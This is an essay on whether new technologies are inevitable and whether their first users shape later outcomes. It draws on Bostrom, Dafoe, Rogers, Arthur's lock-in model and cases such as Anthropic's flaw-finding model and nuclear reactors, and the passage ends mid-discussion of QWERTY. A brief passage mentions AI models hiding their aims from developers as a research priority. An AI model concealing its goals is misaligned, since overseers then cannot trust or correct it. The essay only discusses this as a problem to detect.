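# Influencing who uses powerful AI first, and for what

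## What can still be chosen when a technology is coming anyway?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A software company can use such a model to find and repair flaws in its own product, and a criminal can use it to find the same flaws and break in. Anthropic expected the capability to spread before long, possibly to people not committed to using it safely, but it was still undecided whether defenders or attackers would use it first.

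Writers in sociology, economics, philosophy and, lately, AI policy have studied cases where a new technology is coming and no single party can stop it by holding back. People may still be able to influence who can use the technology before it is generally available (the *first users*) and what those users do with it before its use is widespread (the *first uses*). Some writers expect the first users' choices to shape what follows for decades, while others expect competition to cancel those choices quickly. Still others deny that the technology was bound to come.

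### What "inevitable" can mean

Someone who calls a technology inevitable may be making any of five claims. For the flaw-finding model they are:

- that it arrives at all, so that somebody, at some date, has a machine that finds flaws better than people do;
- that it arrives at a certain time, in 2026 and not in 2036;
- that it arrives in a certain order relative to other things, for instance before any machine that can repair flaws as fast as they turn up;
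- that a certain party has it first, such as a company, an army or a criminal gang;
- that this party uses it first for a certain task, such as checking hospital software or breaking into banks.

The claim about arrival can be true while the other four are false. In one possible history, the people who maintain the most widely used operating systems and browsers get the model six months before anyone else and spend that time fixing flaws. In another, a thief copies the model in its first week, and a gang exploits the same flaws before the maintainers know about them. Two years later, everyone has the model in both histories, and its arrival could be called inevitable in either, but the losses to hospitals and banks along the way would be very different.

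In practice, the five affect one another. A capability that arrives early goes to whoever is ahead at the time, so a change in timing can also change the first user. "Open" means only that the technology's arrival does not settle the matter, and something else may still settle it. For example, if developers always sell to the highest bidder, the first user is about as predictable as the arrival.

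### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave a careful version of the claim that technologies will arrive anyway, which he called the *technological completion conjecture*. It holds that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The reasoning is that neglect only delays a capability. If nobody funds the direct route, an indirect one may turn up, or general progress in instruments and theory may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

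Bostrom also set out how the conjecture could fail. A capability might be allowed by the laws of physics but too hard to achieve with any amount of work. Or a technology might be within reach but never get built, even though research continues. The conjecture is also conditional on research continuing, so someone could accept it and still expect research to stop for good before the list is complete.

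The conjecture concerns basic capabilities, not particular machines, and it holds whether a capability arrives next spring or in the year 3000. Bostrom allowed that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or there might be a slow trickle of invention instead. He wrote that even if every capability is eventually developed, the results may depend on the order of development, the laws and customs around each technology, people's choices, and chance. Having a capability also doesn't determine whether or how people use it.

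So the conjecture doesn't support the claim that a given model will spread *soon*. Anthropic based its forecast on the recent rate of AI progress. A reader could therefore accept either the conjecture or the forecast while doubting the other.

### Choosing technologies and choosing users

Some years before he named the conjecture, Bostrom drew a practical lesson from similar premises in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that if a technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing it. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, so a ban cannot be fully enforced unless the technology needs rare materials or large factories. Imperfect enforcement may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be the end of humanity if it released a self-replicating machine into the natural environment.

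On this argument, people can affect how fast technologies develop and potentially the order in which they appear. Bostrom called the corresponding policy *differential technological development*. It means slowing down the implementation of harmful technologies and speeding up that of useful ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, that meant speeding up vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

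The scientist Michael Nielsen thinks Bostrom gives up on bans too easily. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) points out that locks on a house are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. Opponents of nuclear power never stopped it altogether, but they plausibly made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to develop that nobody did. If that is right, commercial potential depends partly on public sentiment, and the condition Bostrom's argument starts from is less certain than it looks.

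Nielsen's more troublesome objection is that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective. A missile shield can defend a country, but it may also make that country readier to strike first because it is safe from retaliation. Bostrom's own view of AI has shifted. In 2002 he listed superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, among the technologies to pursue early, because it could help against the dangers of nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom). By 2014 his best guess was that AI should come a little more slowly than it would by default.

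Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a post about its programme of early access for defenders, describes cybersecurity as a field where new capabilities can help attackers and defenders alike. Speeding up or slowing down the flaw-finding model changes when both groups get it, so choosing between technologies doesn't help here. Choosing between users does, because defenders will use the model to fix flaws and attackers will use it to exploit them. Differential technological development changes which technologies come sooner, whereas influence over first use can take the technology and even its date as given, and change who has it and what they do with it.

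Influencing who uses a technology overlaps with influencing the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom's 2002 definition of differential technological development covers implementing technologies, which includes using them. For nanotechnology, he preferred that defences be in place before many independent powers had offensive capabilities, which is partly a question of who has which technology. He also thought that developments that help offence and defence equally were still an advantage if responsible countries made them. Early use can also change the order in which technologies arrive, for example if the first user spends the early months building an automatic repair tool.

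### How a technology spreads

Being first matters only in relation to what follows, which is usually called *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from its first users to everyone else. The American sociologist Everett Rogers popularized the theory of diffusion in the 1960s. *Complex Adaptive Systems and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, Medina and colleagues, 2005) defines it as a process in which an innovation spreads through communication channels, over time, among the members of a social system. The first important studies were of hybrid seed corn in Iowa, which farmers took more than ten years to adopt. Most of them first planted it on only a fraction of their land.

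The total number of adopters usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. It rises slowly while there are few adopters to learn from, then steeply as each new adopter tells others, and then flattens because hardly anyone is left to tell. Rogers divided the population into five groups by how many standard deviations their adoption date falls from the average.

| Group | Share of adopters | Who they tend to be |
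|---|---|---|
| Innovators | first 2.5% | Venturesome, well connected outside their own area, rich enough to absorb a failure |
| Early adopters | next 13.5% | Respected locally; others ask their opinion before trying something new |
| Early majority | next 34% | Deliberate for some time and seldom lead |
| Late majority | next 34% | Sceptical; move under economic need or pressure from peers |
| Laggards | last 16% | Isolated, often poor, unable to afford a mistake |

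An innovation reaches what Rogers called critical mass when enough people have adopted it for its spread to sustain itself. He thought the most important part of the process lay between about 10 percent adoption and 20 or 25 percent, and that beyond this it was probably impossible to stop an innovation. If he was right, anyone who wants to influence a technology's course has to do it while very few people are using it.

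The CT scanner, which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays, shows how fast that period can go by. By one set of estimates, American hospitals and clinics had 6 scanners in 1973, 202 in 1975, 901 in 1977 and 1,471 in 1980. Federal agencies tried to slow the purchases and steer the machines to sensible places, but David Banta, who ran the health programmes of the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, could find no demonstrable effect. Scanners clustered in places like Beverly Hills and the Upper East Side of Manhattan, while rural and poor districts were unlikely to have one. Money determined who got scanners first, although nothing about the technology required that.

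Rogers's scheme fits this subject imperfectly, because his innovators select themselves by being rich and bold, whereas the owner of a restricted AI model selects its first users. The Open University also records a complaint that Rogers treated adoption as a simple yes or no and the innovation as largely unchanging, which suits a seed better than a factory robot system. Rogers did later write about "re-invention", the changes that users make to a technology as it spreads. With a lot of re-invention, later users may receive something that the first users have already altered.

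### What an action changes

If a technology will spread anyway, an action deserves credit only for its *counterfactual effect*, which is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without the action.

Suppose a foundation pays a team $1.2 million to use an AI model to find security flaws in the software that hospitals use, and the repairs prevent 30 break-ins a month. Over five years, that comes to 1,800 break-ins prevented, at about $670 each. But if another group would have done the same work eight months later, the foundation's money bought only eight months of protection, or 240 break-ins prevented, at $5,000 each.

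The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Suppose there was a 75% chance that the other group would have done the work eight months later, and a 25% chance that nobody would have done it within the five years. The expected effect is then 0.75 × 240 + 0.25 × 1,800 = 630 prevented break-ins, 450 of which come from the less likely case. The number of break-ins can also vary by month. If the eight-month delay is certain, but attackers get a comparable model at the start of the fifth month and would then have managed 200 break-ins a month at unrepaired hospitals, doing the work eight months earlier prevents 4 × 30 + 4 × 200 = 920 break-ins. The other group may also turn to other useful work when it finds the job done.

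When the stakes are higher, this kind of reasoning can reverse its conclusion several times. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, gave the example of funding nanotechnology. Its benefits are a reason to fund it, and the weapons it might make possible are a reason not to. But if responsible people abstain, irresponsible people will build it, which is a reason to fund it after all. If the responsible people are already ahead, though, extra money only brings the danger closer and leaves less time to prepare. But perhaps nobody prepares seriously until a large project is under way, in which case starting one early could allow more time for that. And if superintelligence could remove the risk from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could not remove the risk from superintelligence, it would be better to hold nanotechnology back and face superintelligence first.

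Bostrom used this to illustrate how hard it is to know when one has finished thinking, not to give advice on nanotechnology. Several of the reversals come from changing an assumption about who would otherwise build the technology, when, and with how much preparation. A claim to have influenced first use depends on the same kinds of guesses, which are seldom easy to check.

### Who has some influence

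Bostrom wrote in 2002 that "we" can affect the rate of development, and that the extent depends on who "we" are. In *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn address their recommendations to states, AI firms, investors and non-governmental organisations, among others.

A developer has the most direct control over who uses a model, as long as nobody else has an equivalent. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to a small group of partners (Willison, 2026). When it later widened the group, it looked for organisations whose code many others depend on. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

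Governments can restrict who buys a technology. ASML has a near monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and in 2018 the United States pressed it to limit sales to China. People in the industry have told Nielsen that ASML's advantage is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks copying it might take well over a decade. Few software developers can count on an advantage that is so hard to copy.

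Governments are also large buyers, and buyers influence which uses come first by paying for them. Some federal policies were meant to slow the spread of CT scanners, while federal health agencies were reimbursing the patient fees that covered much of the machines' cost. A hospital chain or a defence ministry that promises to buy a tool for one task gives developers a reason to work on that task before others.

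Funders can pay for uses that have no such customer, such as checking free software that everybody relies on and no company owns. Independent groups of researchers and campaigners have the least bargaining power. In Bostrom's nanotechnology example, a small group of this kind can do little about a national research budget, and opposing the field makes enemies of the people who work in it. The group may do better to befriend the scientists and persuade them to add some safeguards.

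## How inevitable are new technologies?

Developers, governments, buyers and funders all have some influence over who gets a technology first, but other people may undo what they achieve. A company that refuses to build a weapon may just lose the contract to a rival that builds the same weapon a year later. *Technological determinism* is a family of views according to which this happens so regularly that technology follows a largely fixed course, and shapes society more than people's choices shape technology.

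Few scholars call themselves technological determinists. Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled hearing in the Cornell department where he began his doctorate that determinism was a straw man nobody serious believed. Dafoe thought his colleagues were dismissing something true, and in 2015 he published a partial defence of determinism.

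### A family of claims

Dafoe separated several claims that share one name, and a reader can accept some without the others. The easiest to accept is what he calls technological politics, meaning that people build their aims into things, which then go on shaping behaviour. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Another is technological momentum, meaning that people find it hard to leave a system once they have put money into it and formed habits around it. American cities that spread out for the car now struggle to grow a dense, walkable centre. The political theorist Langdon Winner stressed unintended consequences, which can leave a society with an outcome nobody chose.

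The strongest claims of inevitability came from an older generation of writers. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine" as a force that people merely serve. Jacques Ellul wrote of *la technique*, roughly the pursuit of whatever works best. He argued that people make choices, but under coercion, and that *la technique* determines what they choose.

These claims have opposite implications for anyone hoping to influence first use. If boulevards and car-shaped cities are typical, early choices matter a great deal because later generations have to live with them, but if Ellul was right, the first users had no real choice.

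Dafoe also noticed that scholars' conclusions depend on how closely they look. Those who study meetings, letters and workshops tend to conclude that individuals and ideas decide what happens, while those who study centuries tend to find a course that nobody controls. He thinks each view can be right at its own scale. Someone watching a pond can see that wind and thrown stones make waves, but would be wrong to deny that the Moon causes tides in the sea.

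As examples of large-scale patterns, Dafoe cites the economies of Germany and Japan, which returned to their pre-war growth paths within a decade of the Second World War, and Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He accepts that determinists still have to explain what causes such patterns, just as someone who observes the tides has to explain how the Moon pulls the sea.

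### How competition forces adoption

Dafoe's explanation is military and economic competition. Opponents of determinism like to say that a technology only opens a door, and nobody has to walk through. He replies that competition forces people through it. The process has four steps:

1. A new technique appears, and most groups are free to ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that makes that group richer or stronger in war.
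3. That group can now undersell, outbid or threaten its neighbours.
4. The neighbours either adopt the technique or lose resources to the group that has it.

Whichever way the last step goes, societies that use the technique gain a larger share of the world's people and wealth. Local tastes and culture still decide a lot, but only within the limits that competition allows. In his thesis, Dafoe placed the natural environment above competition as a further limit, since a society can win all its wars and still ruin the land it lives on.

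Wars are rare, so most of the pressure comes from anticipating them. A government may adopt a weapon because its generals imagine the war they would lose without it, much as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building and crashing one after another. Dafoe concedes that this makes his mechanism hard to confirm by studying individual cases. A historian in the archive finds generals who believed in military greatness, not an invading army, and can just as well attribute the decision to that belief.

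### Japan after 1853

To get around this problem, Dafoe looked for a society that had openly gone against what competition rewards, and chose Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 250 years, restored a feudal order with the samurai at the top. Japan already had cannon and firearms, but the shoguns gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them a stipend not to make guns. Dafoe overstates the result when he says that the country lost the technology, since farmers kept matchlocks to scare animals off their crops. But Japan did stop keeping up with European weapons, and for two centuries it did not suffer for it.

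Meanwhile, Western countries took the second step, using steam power and heavy industry to become richer and better armed. They took the third in 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived to open Japan to trade. His steamships moved upwind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon and, according to Dafoe, gave the Japanese white flags so they could signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He said he would return in a year with more ships to finish the negotiations.

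That left Japan with the fourth step, which was to adopt the new technologies or give way. Rival groups fought over which to do for about fifteen years. The winners restored the emperor and sent people abroad to collect books on every industrial technique. Decades later, Japan was strong enough to compete with the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

Dafoe finds the case compelling because it is so clean, and he admits that few others are. The refusal also lasted more than two hundred years. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, pointed out that Japan is an island, and that a state on the Asian steppe would have had far less time. The mechanism alone therefore does not determine when such a refusal ends, which depends on how far away the rivals are and, as Dafoe says, on how long they choose not to use their strength.

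Historians dispute how much weapons explain even in cases like this. *Guns and Government* (2017), a comparison of Europe and Japan, describes one camp that treats gunpowder as the main cause of political change and another that argues for several causes. It suggests that the determinist account is more popular with the public partly because it is simple, and acknowledges that critics have not agreed on an alternative. Roland's *Is military technology deterministic?* (2020) concludes that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic. Dafoe's mechanism is compatible with that conclusion because it requires only strong pressure, such as that on a shogun who was free to refuse Perry but would probably have lost.

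### Where the system does not push back

In 2025 Dafoe drew on the theory to advise people who want to change things to put their effort where the result will last. He said that history is not the sum of everyone's efforts, because an effort in one direction can provoke opposition that is weaker, equally strong or even stronger.

His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers. Researchers worried about AI safety developed it, but companies would have needed something similar anyway, because an assistant that ignores what its users want doesn't sell. Dafoe suggests that without those researchers it might have come two years later. Their contribution would then be those two years, just as the foundation in the hospital example bought eight months of protection. He still considers safety research a very good bet,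 and recommends looking for the parts that the market would not pay for in time. One candidate is detecting models that hide their aims from their developers, since that problem may not appear until the models are already dangerous.

He thinks differential technological development is important but is more doubtful about it. Someone has to spot two paths that would each work with a little more effort, then foresee where each would lead. Anyone who could reliably do the first could make a lot of money, so such openings should be rare. Choosing the first users of an existing technique avoids the first problem, because nobody has to guess whether the technique will work, but someone still has to predict the consequences.

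### Inventions made more than once

Dafoe's mechanism explains why people adopt a technique that already exists. The evidence that somebody was bound to invent it is older and consists largely of lists. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, gives some of the best-known examples: Newton and Leibniz with calculus, Darwin and Wallace with natural selection, and Bell and Gray with the telephone. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, though they thought nobody could know this in advance.

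The sociologist Robert Merton had counted 261 cases of multiple discovery, in which people independently make the same discovery, by 1961, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily, and remarked that people had been rediscovering the idea itself since the early nineteenth century. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Funders and governments can affect how many people work on a problem, so even on Merton's account they can influence whether a discovery becomes inevitable.

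Dafoe makes a similar argument about timing in AI. The main ideas behind training neural networks existed long before they were much use, because computing was too expensive. Once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could try them, so the breakthrough was unlikely to come much later than it did.

A recent pair of results looks like another case of simultaneous discovery. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. According to Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, one of the company's internal models found the core of a faster method on October 16, 2026, with no human input. Ten days later OpenAI released a refutation produced by its own AI. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs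 within days. Anthropic's model cannot have copied a proof that OpenAI had not yet published. Still, the two companies train similar systems on much the same literature, so this is weaker evidence of independent discovery than the case of Newton and Leibniz. Mathematics is also an imperfect guide to technology, because a conjecture is either true or false, whereas inventors can usually build a machine in several ways.

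None of these lists gives the rate at which multiple invention occurs, and even a high rate would be weaker evidence of inevitability than it seems. Suppose that 1,000 inventions are within reach in some decade, and that teams hit on them at random, with an average of one team per invention. Then about 368 would have no inventor, 368 would have one, and 264 would have two or more, so 42% of the 632 inventions made that decade would be multiples. A historian would find many multiples but have no record of the 368 that nobody made. If the average rose to three teams per invention, only about 50 would be missed. Somebody may still make the missed ones in a later decade, as Bostrom's completion conjecture implies.

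The lists also contain almost nothing about how the inventions were used. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain invented the jet engine independently in the 1930s, so it would probably have been invented even without one of them. By the end of the decade their countries were at war, and it mattered a good deal which air force would have jets first and what it would use them for.

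### Roads that people did or didn't take

From about the 1980s, many historians and sociologists of technology turned against determinism. These social constructivists, as they call themselves, trace how particular people settled what form a technology would take. They find dead ends, detours and inventors who did not know what they were inventing. Neither the bicycle nor the aeroplane had to look the way it does.

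The bicycle could have looked different, but that doesn't show that it might never have been invented. Someone who thinks new technologies are bound to arrive can therefore accept most of this work. It is still the most relevant evidence on first use, because it examines who shaped a technology early on and what they wanted it for.

Competition can later undo such choices. Dafoe takes an example from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical power, who thought Britain's small, locally controlled power stations suited its idea of democracy. Britain kept them until around the Second World War, when their extra cost became too high and it moved to a national grid. Determinists will stress that Britain eventually gave up the local stations, while constructivists will stress that it kept them for decades.

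Matthijs Maas, who writes on the history of technology and the future of AI, argues in *No True Scotland* that people dismiss too many cases in which societies developed technology along different paths. For example, Cahokia, a large pre-Columbian city in North America, had a complex hierarchy but no writing system. Pacific navigators memorised routes using charts made of sticks. Neolithic Britons living close to subsistence built Silbury Hill, which is comparable to the pyramids of Giza in age and volume.

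The main reason for setting such cases aside comes from the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who argued that before capitalism no "economic force field" guided technical change, so its path was more accidental than it is now. Maas answers that scholars still disagree about whether coal, a large population, the printing press, a culture of improvement, plain luck or something else made the Industrial Revolution possible. Until they agree, nobody can say which older societies were heading for a dead end. He adds that durable things are overrepresented in the surviving record. For example, in the second century the Kushan empire built wooden towers at least 400 feet high in what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down.

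Maas argues well that there is no single sensible order of invention. His examples are weaker evidence against Dafoe, because many of the societies in them had little contact with one another, and without contact there is no competition to make them converge. His stronger objection to Dafoe is that states with elaborate technology have sometimes fallen to rivals who lacked it, as when the Sea Peoples attacked the kingdoms of the Bronze Age Mediterranean. The third step of the mechanism fails when the better-equipped side loses.

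Nuclear technology offers modern evidence of restraint too, since opponents seem to have made some kinds of it too expensive to develop. Nielsen points out that engineers have explored far fewer possibilities there than they might have. Nobody knows what the unexplored ones would have been worth. Raising the cost of development may work less well for AI, because a tiny team with little money can often outperform a leading system a few years after a large team built it.

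### When talk of inevitability makes itself true

Constructivists also object to determinism because of its effect on people who hear it. If experts talk as though human-level AI will inevitably arrive with certain properties, citizens may stop asking whether they want it or what other forms it could take. Determinism also gives developers an excuse, since they need not feel responsible for building something they believe will be built anyway. Dafoe replies that a naive picture of what is possible leaves reformers worse off, because they will direct their effort where it achieves nothing.

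Both sides may be right, depending on what each developer stands to gain. Suppose two labs are deciding whether to build something dangerous. For each lab, the outcome is worth 4 if both wait, 3 if it builds alone, 2 if both build, and 0 if it waits while the other builds. A lab that thinks the other has a 20% chance of building does better to wait (an expected value of 3.2, against 2.8 for building). If talk of inevitability raises that estimate to 50%, it does better to build (2.5 against 2). The other lab reasons the same way, so both build, and the forecast comes true because they believed it.

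If building alone were worth 5 instead, with the other payoffs unchanged, building would be the better choice whatever a lab believed about its rival, and talk would make no difference. So the objection is strong when developers would rather hold back if they could trust the others to do so, but weak when each wants to get ahead regardless. Moore's law may partly fit the first case, because chip companies planned their products around the trend they expected.

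### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In late 2026 the leaders of two AI companies said publicly that they would accept limits if others did. In *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen over time, but a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control by building it, and that every leading lab should be willing to say the same.

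Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Labs would promise not to go beyond a given score until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour to an agreed standard. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures to start things off. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stood.

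In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate. He wants to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight, but he doubts that a limit can be based on perplexity alone. Perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes them capable. Labs could also game it easily, and a limit on it would push them to invest more in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* mentions that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for coordination on the pace of AI development.

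The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the OpenAI essay, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, since labs could keep loosening limits that they set themselves. The OpenAI essay also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and a company near the front has commercial reasons to like a rule that also holds back its rivals. But Pachocki went beyond talk by giving away information that competitors can use. The exchange is fair evidence that some leading developers think they could change the pace together. Neither company has suggested that it would slow down much alone, as one would expect from Dafoe's mechanism.

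### Which kinds of inevitability the evidence supports

Someone who calls a technology inevitable may be making any of five claims, and the best supported is that it will *arrive at all*. Multiple discovery shows that inventions seldom depend on one person, and Dafoe's mechanism explains why a useful invention is hard to refuse forever. The support is good for techniques that bring wealth or military strength and that many people are looking for, but weak for anything else, because nobody keeps a list of inventions that never arrived.

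The evidence on *timing* is mixed. Cheap computing made advances in AI likely within a fairly narrow period, and the two refutations in October 2026 came very close together. But Japan held off firearms for two centuries, and opponents of nuclear power may have kept some designs off the market for decades. The arrival of a technology seems hardest to delay or speed up when many rivals are close behind one another.

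Some of the order in which technologies appear is fixed because some technologies depend on others. Dafoe finds it hard to imagine nuclear power before coal. But he also observes that nothing prevented people from inventing the seat belt before the car, and Maas's examples suggest that societies can develop technologies in more orders than one would guess from a glance at European history.

Multiple discovery is evidence against inevitability when the question is *who has a technology first*. If Bell and Gray could both produce a telephone, neither was bound to be first. There may still be only a few contenders. In October 2026, a well-informed person could have guessed that a leading AI company would refute the hypothesis, but would have had trouble guessing which one.

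Multiple discovery offers no evidence about a technology's *first use*, and the constructivists' histories suggest that it often depended on who was involved. But competition favours some uses over others. Breaking into banks and selling them secure software are both profitable, so somebody will probably try both early. Checking free software that no company owns is profitable for almost nobody, so it will come early only if somebody decides to fund it.

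## Does it matter who uses a technology first?

Funders and large buyers can arrange some of a technology's first uses. The effect of a small early choice can grow and still be noticeable ten years later if later users benefit from having what others already have, but it becomes too small to notice if they follow only their own preferences.

Economists call a process *path-dependent* when its outcome depends on early events that could have gone differently. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway track. George Stephenson had worked on coal tramways near Newcastle whose rails were 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he kept that gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Engineers have mostly favoured a wider gauge than Stephenson's, but over half of the world's railway routes now use his, because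 builders had good reason to match each new line to the lines it joined.

### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

The standard model of this kind of process comes from W. Brian Arthur, then an economist at Stanford. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and nobody has a habit of driving on the left or the right. Drivers choose sides more or less at random until one side gets far enough ahead, and then everybody joins it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and something as small as a dog running into the road might have decided it.

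In the full model, which Arthur published in its best-known form in 1989, buyers choose between two new technologies, A and B, instead of two sides of the road. They arrive one at a time, in random order. Each buyer's old machine has just worn out, so the buyer cannot wait, and each picks A or B and keeps it. Half the buyers, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. How much a buyer benefits depends on taste and on how many earlier buyers chose each technology (*n*A and *n*B).

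| Type of buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | *a*R + *r* × *n*A | *b*R + *r* × *n*B |
| S | *a*S + *s* × *n*A | *b*S + *s* × *n*B |

The *a* and *b* terms represent the buyers' tastes, so *a*R is larger than *b*R, and *b*S is larger than *a*S. The *r* and *s* terms are the amounts that each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. When they are positive, the technology has *increasing returns*. This can happen because makers learn from their early customers or because more people know how to operate the machine.

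An S-type buyer abandons B when A's payoff is higher, which happens when

*n*A − *n*B > (*b*S − *a*S) / *s*.

The right-hand side is the strength of the buyer's preference divided by the value of one more fellow user. R-types have a similar threshold for abandoning A. Once A's lead passes the S-types' threshold, both types choose A, so every new buyer adds to the lead and nobody buys B again. This is called *lock-in*, a state in which an early choice has become very hard or impossible to reverse.

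Suppose the buyers are hospitals choosing between two record systems. An S-type hospital would pay $5,500 extra to have B, but each earlier adopter of a system makes it worth $1,000 more to the next hospital. The S-type hospital still chooses B if A is five hospitals ahead, but it chooses A if the lead is six, because that lead is worth $6,000.

By contrast, if earlier adopters don't change a technology's value to later ones (*constant returns*), everybody follows their own taste, and A's lead varies randomly, like a gambler's winnings on fair coin tosses. After 10,000 purchases, a typical lead is about 100, which gives the leader 50.5% of the market. Three extra early customers for A would still count towards its total, but their effect would be too small to detect among the random variation.

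With *diminishing returns*, each adoption makes a technology less attractive to the next buyer. Hydroelectric power is an example, because the best dam sites are used first. If A gets too far ahead, even R-types choose B, which shrinks A's lead. Arthur showed that market shares approach fifty-fifty under both constant and diminishing returns, whatever order the buyers arrive in. That order can decide which technology wins only under increasing returns.

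### Three adoptions arranged in advance

Suppose somebody who favours A persuades three extra hospitals to adopt it before anyone else arrives. The effect is easy to work out because A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival until it hits a threshold. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical appendix, treats these changes in the lead as a gambler's ruin problem.

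Suppose lock-in comes when either technology leads by 6 adoptions. A's chance of winning is then 0 if it is 6 behind and 1 if it is 6 ahead. At any lead in between, the next arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one, so A's chance is the average of its chances at the two neighbouring leads. A's chance therefore rises linearly with its lead *x* and equals (6 + *x*)/12, which is 50% with no arranged adoptions and 75% with three.

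If lock-in needs a lead of 60, the same three adoptions raise A's chance only to 63/120, or 52.5%. The threshold would be that high if each earlier adopter were worth about $92 to a hospital instead of $1,000. The contest would also take 3,600 arrivals on average instead of 36.

This assumes that the two types are equally common. If 55% of arrivals prefer B and the threshold is 6, A's chance is 23% without help and 50% with three arranged adoptions, so those adoptions make up for A being slightly less popular. With a threshold of 60, A's chance is less than one in 90,000 even with the three adoptions. When lock-in is slow, what most buyers want decides the outcome, and anyone trying to arrange first uses would do better to change the product than to recruit a few customers.

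Intervening early costs less. When A leads by 6, the next S-type hospital would take B instead for a payment of just over $500, but when A leads by 100, it would need $94,500. Arthur concluded that small subsidies or taxes have no effect once a market has locked in. He also noted that lock-in isn't guaranteed even with increasing returns, because both technologies can survive if the benefits of experience run out at some point.

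### The Navy's reactor

In the hospital example, the first users matter only because they come first. First users' needs can matter too, as Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990). Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries off the heat and slows the neutrons. Britain and France began with gas-cooled reactors, and Canada developed one that used heavy water.

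The first customer for the light-water reactor was the United States Navy, which wanted a compact engine for submarines. In the 1950s the American government was in a hurry to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear technology, so it adapted the submarine reactor for power stations. In Puffert's summary of Cowan's argument, the political value of a quick demonstration outweighed the value of finding the most efficient design. Engineers then gained experience with light water, which made it the sensible choice for the next station. Cowan thought there were good scientific reasons to believe that other designs might have been better if they had received as much development.

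Power stations came to use a reactor design that engineers had chosen for submarines, even though a power station doesn't need a small reactor as a submarine does. This is probably the best historical evidence that a first user's needs can keep shaping a technology after most users want something else.

But the history fits Arthur's model less neatly than it seems to, because the model leaves out governments and companies that back a particular technology. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, which accepts Cowan's account, notes that gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. If the number of early civilian adopters had decided the matter, gas-cooled reactors would have won. But the American government backed light water, and in the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete light-water plants at fixed prices, losing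 money to win orders.

Nobody can check whether a rival would have been better, since no rival received the same investment. Britain's later gas-cooled reactors aren't encouraging. Builders started work on Dungeness B in 1965, but it didn't produce electricity until 1983.

### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter jammed when neighbouring typebars struck in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce the jamming, and the arms maker Remington began producing the machine in 1873. It sold badly, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival makers soon offered other keyboards.

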